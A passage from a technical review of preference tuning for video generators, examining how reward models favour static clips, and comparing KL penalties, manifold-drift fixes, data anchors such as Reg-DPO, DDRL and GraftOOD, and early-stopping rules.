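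To find suspect clips, Astrolabe ranks them by each of its $M$ rewards. With $q_{i,m}$ for the rank of clip $i$ on reward $m$, the disagreement $d_i$ is the rank on a primary reward $p$ minus the average rank on the others:

$$d_i = q_{i,p} - \frac{\sum_{m\ne p} q_{i,m}}{M-1}$$

Higher numbers must mean better ranks, because Zhang and colleagues treat large positive values as signs of hacking. The next table uses invented ranks from 1 (worst) to 24 (best), with VQ as the primary reward.

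| Clip | VQ | MQ | TA | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog stands still | 24 | 7 | 3 | 24 − 5 = **19** |
| Dog trots | 20 | 19 | 18 | 20 − 18.5 = 1.5 |
| Dog runs, with blur | 9 | 16 | 23 | 9 − 19.5 = −10.5 |

Astrolabe penalizes a chosen share of the clips with positive disagreement, starting with the clip whose disagreement is largest. If ten clips have positive disagreement and the share is 10%, it penalizes only the clip of the still dog, which has the largest value.

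The example depends on MQ ranking the still dog low, but in the editing test with frozen clips, VideoReward's MQ rose as motion disappeared. If MQ ranked the still dog 22nd, the disagreement would fall to 11.5. If the prompt were only "a dog on a beach", TA might rank it 20th, and the disagreement would drop to 3. The still dog could then avoid the penalty because all three rewards score it highly.

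Zhang and colleagues' guarantee for the method rests on the same condition. They prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[R^*] \ge \mathbb{E}[\hat R] - \epsilon_{\text{safe}} - P\big(\epsilon_{\text{risk}} + 2R_{\max}\sqrt{L_{\text{KL}}}\big)$$

where $R^*$ is what people truly prefer, $\hat R$ is the measured reward, $P$ is the share of suspect clips, $R_{\max}$ bounds the true preference and $L_{\text{KL}}$ is the velocity penalty on suspect clips. The proof assumes that the measured reward is off by at most $\epsilon_{\text{safe}}$ on all other clips. A shared preference for stillness breaks that assumption. The proof also assumes that the average error on the reference model's suspect clips is at most $\epsilon_{\text{risk}}$. Astrolabe resets its reference as GARDO does, and if the tuned model has already lost motion by then, the stiller model becomes the new standard.

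The penalty is very weak, with a coefficient of 0.0001. In the numerical example, a reference prediction of −1.0 would move the best clip's target from −1.2 to about −1.19998. Astrolabe averages the penalty over suspect clips only, so its effect on each clip is somewhat stronger, but still tiny. LoRA training, the moving average and the mix of rewards probably do more to keep the generator stable.

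The ablations, on Causal-Forcing, measure motion only through MQ:

| Training on Causal-Forcing | HPSv3 | MQ | TA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 9.48 | 1.69 | −0.015 |
| VQ only | 10.92 | 1.58 | −0.075 |
| MQ only | 9.31 | 1.82 | −0.058 |
| VQ and TA | 10.71 | 1.62 | 0.055 |
| All three, uniform penalty of 0.0001 | 10.52 | 1.71 | 0.012 |
| All three, uniform penalty of 0.0005 | 10.28 | 1.68 | 0.028 |
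| All three, selective penalty | 10.84 | 1.80 | 0.065 |

Zhang and colleagues report that training on VQ alone produced static frames and lowered MQ. This is some evidence that MQ on grayscale video is sensitive to severe motion collapse in generated clips. The drop was small, though, and adding TA without MQ did not restore the score. The full mixture raised MQ on all three generators, including from 1.65 to 1.71 on Self-Forcing and from 1.51 to 1.64 on LongLive. Zhang and colleagues do not report Dynamic Degree or optical flow for any of the three.

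The selective penalty did better than either uniform one on every score, but that run also updated its reference, so the improvement may not come from the selection. The effect of removing the penalty can't be judged from the scores, because the published scores for the run without a penalty are identical to those for training on VQ and MQ (10.67, 1.74 and −0.068), which suggests a copying error. Zhang and colleagues do report that training without the penalty was unstable and that MQ plateaued early.

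### Does the penalty prevent hacking or delay it?

In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) doubt that a KL penalty prevents hacking. When they tuned image generators, the penalty slowed the rise in reward. Once runs with and without it reached similar rewards, their images showed similar faults, such as missing backgrounds and repeated visual templates, which suggests that the penalty mainly delays hacking. Adding a human-preference reward worked better and kept the backgrounds richer, though hacking could still dominate long training runs.

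They report this observation about KL without measurements, and other image experiments contradict it. Zhu and colleagues compare the two Flow-GRPO models that reached 95% accuracy at placing objects. ImageReward was 0.87 before tuning, 1.03 after tuning with the penalty, and 0.44 after tuning without it. He and colleagues found a similar gap with DiffusionNFT, which reached 94% accuracy and an HPSv3 score of 5.66 without a penalty. With one, it needed three times as many updates to reach 90% accuracy, but its HPSv3 score was 10.04.

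Part of the disagreement may come from comparing models whose accuracy is near its ceiling. At that point, a model trained without a penalty can keep drifting from the original while its accuracy hardly changes, so models with the same accuracy may have drifted by different amounts.

Among all models with the same average reward, the optimum of the KL objective is the one closest to the reference model. At equal reward, the penalty should therefore remove changes that don't raise the reward, such as a color cast that the reward model ignores, but it cannot remove changes that do. If the rewards favor still videos, a penalized generator that reaches the same score as an unpenalized one will probably have lost motion too.

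No video experiment has compared motion with and without a penalty at equal reward. IPRO's runs ended at different rewards, and RVM's anchor tests all included a reward for movement.

### Manifold drift

*Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) offers a different diagnosis for DPO. Most arrays of pixels look like noise, and realistic images occupy only a thin region among them, called the data manifold. The exact optimum of the KL objective stays inside the region that the pretrained model covers, because it only reweights what that model can already make. In practice, DPO changes velocities, and the new path can end outside that region, which Han and colleagues call manifold drift.

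DPO can lower its loss by raising the error on the rejected sample, but the loss does not determine where the model should go instead. Han and colleagues prove that if an update moves the end of a path partly at right angles to the manifold, any small enough step in that direction leaves the manifold. They do not prove that every DPO update leaves the manifold.

Their remedy, ThermoDPO, adds a term for the tuned model's own velocity error on the preferred sample, $\ell^w$. With $\Delta^w$ and $\Delta^l$ for the changes in error on the preferred and rejected samples, the version they tested minimizes

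$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\tau\log\!\left(1+e^{(\Delta^w-\Delta^l)/\tau}+e^{(1-t)^2\ell^w/\tau}\right)\right], \qquad \tau = t/\beta$$

Without the last exponential, this loss is DPO with a strength that varies with the noise. Suppose both errors start at 1, and an update raises the error on the preferred sample to 2 and on the rejected one to 2.5. At $t=0.5$ and $\beta=1$, the DPO part falls from 0.35 to 0.16 even though both errors have grown, while the full loss rises from 0.65 to 0.70.

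Han and colleagues first tested this on a curved surface in three dimensions, with two bumps as the preferred regions. The middle column of the table counts points above the bumps even if they are off the surface.

| Method | In a preferred region | On the surface |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 1 | 92.0% | 0.0% |
| DPO, β = 100 | 43.4% | 88.2% |
| DPO, β = 1, with KL penalty | 51.7% | 87.4% |
| Training on preferred samples only | 93.6% | 88.3% |
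| ThermoDPO, β = 1 | 92.7% | 92.2% |

The KL penalty kept most points on the surface but removed much of the preference gain. Training on the preferred samples alone nearly matched ThermoDPO, so a large part of the benefit comes from imitating good examples.

In their image test, Han and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on pairs chosen for legible text and sampled with a CFG scale of 4.5:

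| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | Objects match prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.59 | 8.68 | 0.63 |
| DPO | 0.70 | 6.83 | 0.46 |
| DPO with KL penalty | 0.92 | 8.58 | 0.62 |
| Training on preferred images only | 0.74 | 9.59 | 0.70 |
| ThermoDPO | 0.87 | 9.46 | 0.65 |

The KL penalty improved all three scores over plain DPO, so it did more than change the speed. But at a CFG scale of 2, text accuracy was almost equal with and without the penalty (0.92 and 0.93), and HPSv3 was lower with it (6.58 against 7.18). ThermoDPO produced better images at the higher scale, but with some loss of text accuracy.

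Han and colleagues did not test video. Manifold drift would explain melting bodies or broken textures better than it explains motion collapse, because pretrained generators already make many nearly still clips. A generator can therefore lose motion without leaving the manifold.

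## Training videos as an anchor in Reg-DPO, DDRL and GraftOOD

A penalty for moving away from the reference model also preserves that model's tendency toward still clips. Another option is to keep training the generator on good videos during preference tuning, by adding the squared velocity error from pretraining, computed on those videos, to the loss. In the earlier example, where a clip's velocity was −1.2 and the frozen model predicted −1.0, a KL penalty pulls the tuned model toward −1.0, while this data term pulls it toward −1.2. The data term is always computed on latents made from the chosen videos, whereas GRPO computes its KL penalty on latents that the tuned model produces, even after that model has drifted.

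Du, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Reg-DPO*, added this term to DPO. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, combined it with GRPO's advantages in a method called DDRL. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraftOOD*, replaced some of the generator's own videos with the output of stronger generators. CoRe, by Su and colleagues, also has a flow-matching anchor.

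### How DPO ended in grid patterns

Du and colleagues tuned Wan2.1-I2V-14B, an image-to-video generator, on preference pairs that need no annotators. The winner is always a real video, and the loser is a video generated from the real one's first frame and caption. They had also tried human labels, but annotators needed about 10 days to label 9,788 pairs of generated videos, and the winner was both clearly better and good in itself in only 11% of them. With equal numbers of pairs, real winners raised Dynamic Degree from 52.1 to 56.8, compared with 54.6 for human-labeled pairs.

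Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2025) had already used real videos as winners in *Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion*, but their losers were copies of the same videos with frames reversed, shuffled or blurred. A reversed clip moves as much as the original, so a model learns little about the amount of motion from those pairs. Du and colleagues' losers are generated and can move less than the real winners, so DPO can learn from the difference in motion.

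Plain DPO became unstable on these pairs. The videos still looked clear after 600 steps, but by step 2,000 they had broken up into a grid-like blur, which was worse by step 6,000. The velocity errors had grown on both winners and losers, which DPO's loss allows.

The gradient explains why the loss then does so little to repair the damage. Let $s$ be the change in error on the winner minus the change on the loser. In Du and colleagues' version of the loss, both videos affect the update with the weight

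$$g = \beta\,\sigma(\beta s)$$

With their setting of $\beta = 500$, $g$ starts at 250 and drops to about 3 by the time $s$ reaches −0.01. The model then learns almost nothing more from the pair, even if its predictions for both videos are poor. Du and colleagues add that in a space with many dimensions, most random moves lead away from any given point, so unconstrained errors tend to grow. This argument is loose because gradient steps aren't random, but their error curves did rise.

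Reg-DPO adds the data term for the winner, with weight $r$:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + r\,\|v_\theta(x_t^w,t)-v^w\|^2$$

The update now pulls the model toward the real video with weight $g+r$ and pushes it away from the generated one with weight $g$. In the adaptive version, $r$ is a multiple of $g$, so setting $r = g$ keeps the pull twice as strong as the push throughout training.

### Eleven settings on Wan2.1-I2V-14B

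Du and colleagues compared the untuned model, plain DPO, five fixed weights and four adaptive ones on 500 test videos. The table lists them roughly from the lightest weight to the heaviest. Each row gives a run's best checkpoint, so the plain DPO row does not show the collapse. The last column gives each setting's total rank points across six VBench dimensions, with 11 points for first place on each.

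| Weight $r$ on real videos | Dynamic Degree | Subject consistency | Motion smoothness | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 68.2 | 93.16 | 98.54 | 30 |
| 0 (plain DPO) | 68.2 | 93.28 | 98.53 | 30 |
| $g/5$ | 68.0 | 93.50 | 98.50 | 35 |
| 25 | 68.6 | 93.29 | 98.54 | 27 |
| 50 | 67.4 | 93.65 | 98.52 | 30 |
| $g/2$ | 69.8 | 93.66 | 98.51 | 38 |
| $g$ | 67.2 | 93.88 | 98.56 | 43 |
| 125 | 63.2 | 93.75 | 98.58 | 44 |
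| $2g$ | 65.8 | 93.85 | 98.61 | 39 |
| 300 | 66.8 | 93.70 | 98.67 | 39 |
| 500 | 62.2 | 93.90 | 98.63 | 45 |

The data term made training smooth from $g$ upward. At $g/2$ and 50, quality fluctuated but did not clearly decline. At $g/5$ and 25, the training curves still swung wildly and quality kept falling.

Heavier weights also tended to reduce motion. The setting with the best sum of ranks, $r = 500$, had the lowest Dynamic Degree, with 30 fewer moving videos out of 500 than the untuned model. Ranks ignore the size of a difference, so a 0.7-point gain in subject consistency can offset a 6-point loss in Dynamic Degree. Du and colleagues chose $r = g$ as their default, which gave only five fewer moving videos than the untuned model.

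They also compared Reg-DPO with training on the real videos alone. These are the Dynamic Degree scores:

| Task and data | Untuned | Real videos only | Plain DPO | Reg-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-to-video, human activities | 52.1 | 46.9 | 56.8 | 54.3 |
| Image-to-video, varied subjects | 68.2 | 59.4 | 68.2 | 67.2 |
| Text-to-video, varied subjects | 34.2 | 40.8 | 49.6 | 40.6 |

Plain DPO had the higher Dynamic Degree in all three tests. Where motion increased, the comparison with generated losers probably caused most of the increase, and imitating the real videos limited it. But Reg-DPO preserved subject consistency better in text-to-video, lowering it from 96.7 to 96.2, while plain DPO lowered it to 95.8. Human raters also preferred Reg-DPO's videos to plain DPO's, by 172 to 123 for visual quality and 181 to 64 for following the prompt, with the rest tied. The data term also made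 DPO usable for long runs.

### Forward and reverse KL in DDRL

The usual KL penalty is a reverse KL divergence, which averages over the tuned model's own videos. DDRL uses the forward KL divergence, which averages over the training data:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\|p_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right], \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{data}}\|p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\!\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\right]$$

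Suppose half the clips in the data show a still dog and half show a running one, and the reference model generates them in the same proportion. The table shows what happens as the tuned model stops generating clips of running dogs.

| Running dogs in the tuned model's clips | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.01% | 0.69 | 3.91 |

The reverse KL levels off at 0.69 because a model that makes only still dogs is making only videos that the reference can also make. The forward KL has no upper limit. In their survey of GRPO methods, Liu and colleagues describe the forward KL as keeping the model from forgetting kinds of videos that are common in the data. It does this only for motion that the data contains.

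With suitable weights on the noise levels, minimizing the forward KL is the same as minimizing the ordinary pretraining loss. DDRL can therefore replace the penalty with plain training on videos, and NVIDIA's project page points out that this removes the need to keep a copy of the reference model. Ye and colleagues prove that their full objective has the optimum

$$p^*(x\mid y) \propto p_{\text{data}}(x\mid y)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

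which is the solution from the start of this reference with the data in place of the reference model. The proof requires a transformation of the reward that their practical algorithm leaves out, so the formula describes actual training only approximately.

Ye and colleagues also argue directly against the reverse KL. When they tuned NVIDIA's video generator Cosmos2.5 using Flow-GRPO with a large KL coefficient of 0.1, the KL divergence stayed level from the middle of training on, yet noise textures appeared in the videos. They attribute this to the tuned model reaching latents on which the reference model had hardly been trained. The reference model's velocities are a poor standard there, and small differences at each step add up over the whole sampling process.

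### Human votes on Cosmos2.5

The main experiments used the 2- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Cosmos2.5 and took about a million GPU-hours. One reward was the average of VideoReward's three scores. Fifteen people, about half of them authors of the paper, compared videos without knowing which method had made them.

After 256 updates, the methods other than DDRL had damaged the generator. When voters compared DanceGRPO, and Flow-GRPO at two penalty strengths, with the untuned model, they preferred the tuned video 4% to 8% of the time and the untuned one 32% to 84% of the time. They preferred DDRL's video 32% of the time and the untuned one 16%. To make the main comparison closer, Ye and colleagues stopped every method at 128 updates. The table gives the text-to-video results for the smaller model. The last column is the share of votes for DDRL minus the share for the other model.

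| Cosmos2.5-2B | VQ | MQ | TA | DDRL's lead in votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | −0.01 | −0.45 | 1.69 | 22.9 points |
| DanceGRPO | 0.49 | 0.16 | 1.50 | 10.5 points |
| Flow-GRPO | −0.02 | −0.43 | 1.67 | 6.7 points |
| DDRL | 0.24 | −0.19 | 1.76 | |

DanceGRPO had the highest total reward and by far the highest MQ, but it lowered TA. Ye and colleagues describe one of its published samples, a video of water boiling in a glass kettle, as static and over-stylized. DDRL gained less than DanceGRPO on VQ and MQ but improved all three scores. The paper says DDRL was the only method to do so, which is true for the smaller model, but Flow-GRPO also improved all three on the 14B model. Voters still favored DDRL on that model, by 7 points in text-to-video and 12 in image-to-video.

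In a separate set of runs, the reward averaged five VBench dimensions (subject consistency, background consistency, motion smoothness, aesthetic quality and imaging quality) but left out Dynamic Degree, so it could favor frozen video. On the 2B model, DDRL raised subject consistency from 0.94 to 0.96 and DanceGRPO raised it to 0.97. DDRL's videos probably had not frozen completely, since voters preferred them to the untuned model's by 9 points. But Ye and colleagues measured neither Dynamic Degree nor optical flow, and a moderate loss of motion could go unnoticed in an overall vote.

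They did find a cheap warning sign. When a tuned model's pretraining loss had risen by more than 10%, its outputs were mostly hacked.

DDRL does not require real footage. In an image test with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it used images generated by the untuned model as the anchor. Text accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.82 with no drop in ImageReward, a preference score not used in training. Flow-GRPO reached 0.85 but lowered ImageReward from 1.13 to 1.03. Part of DDRL's advantage may therefore come from testing the model on clean samples, whether real or generated. The source still matters for motion, because a video generator anchored to its own clips would also learn to reproduce their lack of motion.

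Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results for DDRL in *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models*, where they tuned the image generator Z-Image with four rewards. DDRL reached a slightly lower reward than an ordinary KL penalty in every case. On DEQA, a measure of perceived image quality, it did better than the penalty with two of the rewards and worse with the other two, including a drop from 4.05 to 3.41 with HPSv2.1.

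### Borrowed videos in GraftOOD

Fu and colleagues measured motion directly. They tuned Wan2.1-1.3B with HPSv3 as the only reward, averaging it over the best 30% of frames as in LongCat-Video. The generator makes eight videos for each prompt. In some of these groups of eight, GraftOOD replaces up to four videos with exemplars, which are finished videos from stronger generators such as Seedance, Kling, Veo 3.1 and Sora 2. The exemplar collection contains 9,588 videos for 2,397 prompts.

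GraftOOD builds on FlowAWR, an earlier algorithm by some of the same researchers. FlowAWR gives every noised video a target velocity,

$$v_{\text{target}} = v_{\text{old}} + a\,(v - v_{\text{old}})$$

where $v$ is the video's own velocity and $v_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction of a moving average of recent models. For the generator's own videos, the weight depends on the reward $R_i$:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{R_i/\gamma}}{\text{mean}_j\, e^{R_j/\gamma}} - 1$$

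with $\gamma$ set to the standard deviation of the rewards in the batch. An exemplar always gets $a = 1$. Its target is then simply $v$, which is ordinary training on a good video.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 and a group has four exemplars and four of the generator's own videos, which have HPSv3 scores of 9, 8, 7 and 6. The generator's videos get weights of 1.58, −0.05, −0.65 and −0.87. Suppose also that the video that scored 9 shows a motionless dog. It has more weight than any one exemplar, but less than the four exemplars together, which have a weight of 4. The average excludes the exemplars, so their quality cannot lower the weights of the generator's own videos.

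Fu and colleagues also added exemplars to DiffusionNFT and to Flash-GRPO, a version of GRPO that trains on one denoising step at a time. In the runs shown in the table, exemplars make up half of the group for one prompt in six.

| Wan2.1-1.3B | Dynamic Degree | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 48.61 | 4.70 |
| Flash-GRPO | 28.67 | 5.11 |
| Flash-GRPO with exemplars (FlashOOD) | 58.26 | 5.31 |
| DiffusionNFT | 14.24 | 7.23 |
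| DiffusionNFT with exemplars (NFTOOD) | 41.12 | 6.55 |
| FlowAWR | 4.86 | 8.10 |
| FlowAWR with exemplars (GraftOOD) | 44.41 | 7.32 |

Among algorithms trained without exemplars, those that raised HPSv3 more produced videos with less motion. GraftOOD's gain in HPSv3 was about a quarter smaller than FlowAWR's, but it recovered most of the lost motion. Its subject consistency was 98.20, close to FlowAWR's 98.48 and well above the untuned model's 94.58, so the added motion reduced stability only slightly.

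FlashOOD had the highest Dynamic Degree, but a character loses its shape in one of its sample videos, which shows a dinosaur and a kitten playing basketball. Fu and colleagues point out that a deforming body also produces optical flow, which may have inflated the score. They did not run a human study, so it is unclear how natural GraftOOD's own motion looks.

VideoReward's scores would have misled a developer here. MQ rose from −0.34 to 0.47 when FlowAWR removed almost all motion from the generated videos, and fell to −0.07 when GraftOOD restored it. TA was about the same for the untuned model and FlowAWR (−0.66 and −0.65) and rose to −0.45 with GraftOOD.

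### How many exemplars are enough

Fu and colleagues varied the share of prompts with exemplars and the number of exemplars per group. Sorting the runs by the exemplars' share of all training videos makes the pattern easier to see.

| Prompts with exemplars | Exemplars per group of 8 | Share of all training videos | Dynamic Degree | HPSv3 | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 4.86 | 8.10 | 98.48 |
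| 33% | 1 | 4% | 33.93 | 7.36 | 98.27 |
| 17% | 2 | 4% | 31.41 | 7.60 | 98.18 |
| 50% | 1 | 6% | 46.76 | 7.13 | 98.01 |
| 17% | 4 | 8% | 44.41 | 7.32 | 98.20 |
| 50% | 2 | 13% | 45.72 | 6.54 | 97.17 |
| 33% | 4 | 17% | 45.72 | 6.94 | 97.04 |
| 50% | 4 | 25% | 48.68 | 6.68 | 96.75 |

The generator regained well over half of the lost motion at an exemplar share of 4%, and nearly all of it at 6%. Quadrupling the share from there added about 2 points of Dynamic Degree, while HPSv3 and consistency mostly declined. The two settings at 4% gave similar results although they spread the exemplars differently, so the total amount may matter more than the arrangement. The results don't follow the share perfectly, and with one run per setting, gaps of a point or two mean little.

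### Rewards that did not stop the decline

Fu and colleagues tried to fix the reward before turning to exemplars. Training on MQ alone raised MQ and lowered Dynamic Degree. This is clearer evidence against the public MQ score than the results from the reward mixtures tested with RVM, where another reward could have caused the drop.

When they then added a reward based on optical flow to HPSv3, Dynamic Degree still fell, but more slowly. In Choi and colleagues' experiments on the same generator, a reward of this kind raised Dynamic Degree from 54 to 75.

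The difference most likely comes from the weights. FlowAWR raised HPSv3 by 3.4 points. Under Choi and colleagues' weights, a rise of that size in both HPSv3 terms would add about 0.7 to the total, which the motion reward could match. If HPSv3 instead has a weight of 1, a motion reward that cannot exceed 1 is unlikely to match that gain. Fu and colleagues do not state the weight they used.

The set-ups differ in other ways too. Choi and colleagues also rewarded TA and did not use CFG, whereas Fu and colleagues left out TA and generated videos at a CFG scale of 4.5. An optical-flow reward can evidently work, but only if its weight suits the scale of the other rewards. Using exemplars avoids the need to set this weight, but the developer still has to choose which exemplars to use and how many.

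### What the anchor inherits

A model anchored to training videos with little motion learns to generate little motion. The size of this effect can be calculated for DDRL, whose optimum is the data distribution multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward. In the earlier example with a reward gap of 0.08 and $\beta = 0.1$, the running dog's share was 31% when both dogs were equally common in the data. The share rises to 57% if the data has three running dogs for every still one, and falls to 5% if it has one running dog for every nine still ones. A developer can thus offset a reward that mildly favors stillness by choosing training videos with more motion.

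Du and colleagues' runs on real videos alone may show the same effect. Training on the same varied real footage lowered the image-to-video model's Dynamic Degree from 68 to 59 and raised the text-to-video model's from 34 to 41. Both changes would make sense if the footage scored between 41 and 59 and each model was moving toward that score, but this is a guess because Du and colleagues don't report the footage's Dynamic Degree. The image-to-video model lost motion even though they had removed static scenes from the data. Removing static scenes is therefore not enough to preserve motion if the remaining clips move less than the generator's own videos.

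GraftOOD's exemplars carry a different risk, which is that their selection could favor sharp clips with little motion. Fu and colleagues first picked videos with HPSv3 scores above 7, then filled the gaps with new output from strong generators. They acknowledge that GraftOOD inherits HPSv3's weakness on motion. The exemplars evidently had enough motion to restore it in a model whose output was nearly static. Whether exemplars with more motion would have raised that model above the untuned model's 48.61 is untested. Real footage is also untested, because every exemplar is a generated video.

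A model can fail to learn motion from lively training videos if the training compares only individual frames. *ViRDM* (2026) trains a fast video generator to match a fixed reference distribution. When it compared videos using single-image features, Dynamic Degree was 18.06. Using features from a network that processes whole videos raised it to 48.61. Adding a small optical-flow term, which switches off once a clip moves enough, raised it to 72.02. Reg-DPO, DDRL and GraftOOD are less prone to this problem because their velocity error covers the latent of the whole clip, so it includes wrong movement between frames.

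## Over-training and early stopping in the CoRe experiments

An anchor to real videos slows the loss of motion but may not prevent it. In the CoRe experiments, Su and colleagues tuned Wan2.1-1.3B with a flow-matching anchor, the same kind of data term as in Reg-DPO. After 1,000 steps, the share of moving videos had still fallen from 68% to 28%. Stopping earlier would have limited this loss, but the developers could not have used the reward or the subject consistency score to decide when to stop, because both kept rising as motion declined.

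### Over-optimization in language models

The idea that a learned reward helps up to a point and then does harm was first measured carefully in language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of human judges. They trained other, mostly much smaller reward models on its verdicts, then tuned a language model against one of these and tracked both scores. The score used in training kept rising, while the judge's score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the untuned model, the judge's score followed

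$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model (this $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient). The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and is back at its starting value at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far out. Without a KL penalty, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. A run that peaked at step 300 would therefore have lost all its gains by about step 800. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

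DPO-type methods also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to them, with GPT-4 as the judge.

The fall isn't inevitable, though. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found it in 19% of their experiments in small simulated environments. They also derived a stopping rule that provably avoids it, but using it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, and it requires a known limit on how far the measured reward can differ from the true one. Video developers don't know that limit for their reward models, so they have to judge from the generated videos when to stop.

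### CoRe with a frozen reward

CoRe's reward model is a small network, called the reward head, attached to the generator. It takes the generator's internal features while the latent is still noisy and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Su and colleagues trained the head on preference pairs, froze it, and then tuned the generator to raise the head's score.

Without an anchor, the reward reached about 0.95 within 20 updates. The videos began to blur around step 15, had grid-like artifacts by step 24 and collapsed by step 100.

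With the anchor, the decline was slower:

| Step | Reward | Dynamic Degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency | Head's score, real videos | Head's score, generated videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 | 0.551 | 0.666 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 | 0.554 | 0.753 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 | 0.540 | 0.781 |

The Dynamic Degree scores correspond to 49, 39 and 20 moving videos out of 72. The frozen head uses features from the generator, which change with every update. But the score for real videos stayed near 0.55, so the head did not simply start to rate everything higher. The generated videos also became more alike in the head's features, where the distance between neighboring generated videos fell from 1.16 to 0.74 times the same distance for real ones.

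According to the caption of a reward plot for an anchored run, the reward had no clear upward trend over 2,500 updates, but in the table it rises steadily. The plot may come from another run, or the three checkpoints may happen to fall on a rising stretch of a noisy curve.

A frozen reward of this kind does not always reduce motion. In *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*, Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025) developed the method that CoRe's frozen version follows, and they report gains of up to 56 points in Dynamic Degree on the larger Wan2.1-14B. They also trained on real videos to prevent over-optimization. One likely reason for the different outcome is that their annotators labeled the reward model's training videos specifically for motion quality. CoRe's pairs came from VideoDPO, which also lost motion in the comparison with McSc.

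### Which stopping rule would have worked

Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint every 500 steps and, when a rule triggers, goes back to the last checkpoint that passed. Applied to the anchored run, four simple rules give very different results:

| Stop when | Triggers at | Checkpoint kept | Moving videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward stops rising | Never | Step 1,000 | 20 of 72 |
| Subject consistency falls | Never | Step 1,000 | 20 of 72 |
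| Imaging quality is over 1 point below the start | Step 1,000 | Step 500 | 39 of 72 |
| Dynamic Degree is over 7 points below the start | Step 500 | Step 0 | 49 of 72 |

Only the Dynamic Degree rule detects the decline at the first check. It works because Dynamic Degree was not part of the reward. If the generator trains on an optical-flow reward, as in the RVM experiments, Dynamic Degree is no longer independent of the reward, and the developer needs another measure, such as human ratings of whether the right subject moves.

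The reward can also mislead a developer choosing between methods. *FewStepRL* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tuned a version of Wan2.1 that generates videos in a few steps. One run gained more training reward but lost more on measures not used in training, and its Dynamic Degree of 53.33 was the lowest of seven methods.

The tolerance also matters. Each video is worth 1.4 points of Dynamic Degree, so a tolerance of one or two videos would stop good runs by chance, while a tolerance of 15 points would have allowed the drop at step 500. A developer should set the tolerance before training, because it is easy to find a reason afterward to keep a favorite checkpoint.

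The imaging rule could have triggered at step 500 if it had allowed no drop. But the drop was only 0.84 points, and imaging quality in another CoRe run changed by about that much in 50 steps without a collapse.

Going back to step 0 means giving up on tuning. There may have been a better checkpoint in the first 500 steps, but the checks are too far apart to find it. Full checks take a lot of compute because the developer has to generate a set of finished videos each time. The reward head's scores could help the developer decide when to run one. By step 500, the gap between its scores for generated and real videos had grown from 0.12 to 0.20.

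A second set of results for step 500 shows why one measure is not enough. In the comparison of CoRe's variants, the frozen-reward variant scores 67.06 on Dynamic Degree and 60.01 on imaging quality at step 500, compared with 54.17 and 67.07 in the earlier table. The appendix gives its Dynamic Degree as 0.681, which is 49 videos out of 72. No whole number of videos out of 72 gives 67.06%, so that figure is probably a misprint for 68.06. The misprint would not account for the difference between the two tables, which Su and colleagues do not explain. The 7-point gap in imaging quality suggests that the tables come from separate runs, one in which the videos lost motion but stayed sharp and another in which they kept moving but lost sharpness. The Dynamic Degree rule would have missed the second failure, so a developer needs a limit on each quality that matters.

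The choice of reward model also affects how early in training a check is needed. Su and colleagues built reward heads on features from four depths of the generator. Dynamic Degree fell below 30% after 290 to 850 updates, depending on the head. The better a head's scores tracked the imaging quality of generated videos, the longer the motion lasted. Accuracy on held-out preference pairs was a less reliable guide, since motion lasted longer with the least accurate head than with a more accurate one.

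### Motion that rose and then disappeared

CoRe's remedy is to keep retraining the reward head on the generator's current videos, but retraining alone was not enough. In the following runs, the generator's target was a fixed score of 0.9, and there was no kernel anchor, a term the full method adds.

| Learning rate | Step | Dynamic Degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
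| Untuned | | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 0.000002 | 300 | 89.67 | 63.75 | 95.59 |
| | 400 | 77.78 | 65.60 | 96.59 |
| | 750 | 19.44 | 62.10 | 97.50 |
| 0.000005 | 350 | 83.72 | 62.71 | 94.57 |
| | 400 | 70.83 | 62.79 | 96.32 |
| | 450 | 16.67 | 57.61 | 97.07 |

At the higher learning rate, the number of moving videos dropped from 51 to 12 between steps 400 and 450. A developer who checked every 50 steps could still have gone back to step 400, but one who checked every 500 steps would have found only nearly static videos. In both runs, the checkpoint with the best subject consistency was the worst one for motion, so selecting by subject consistency would have picked it.

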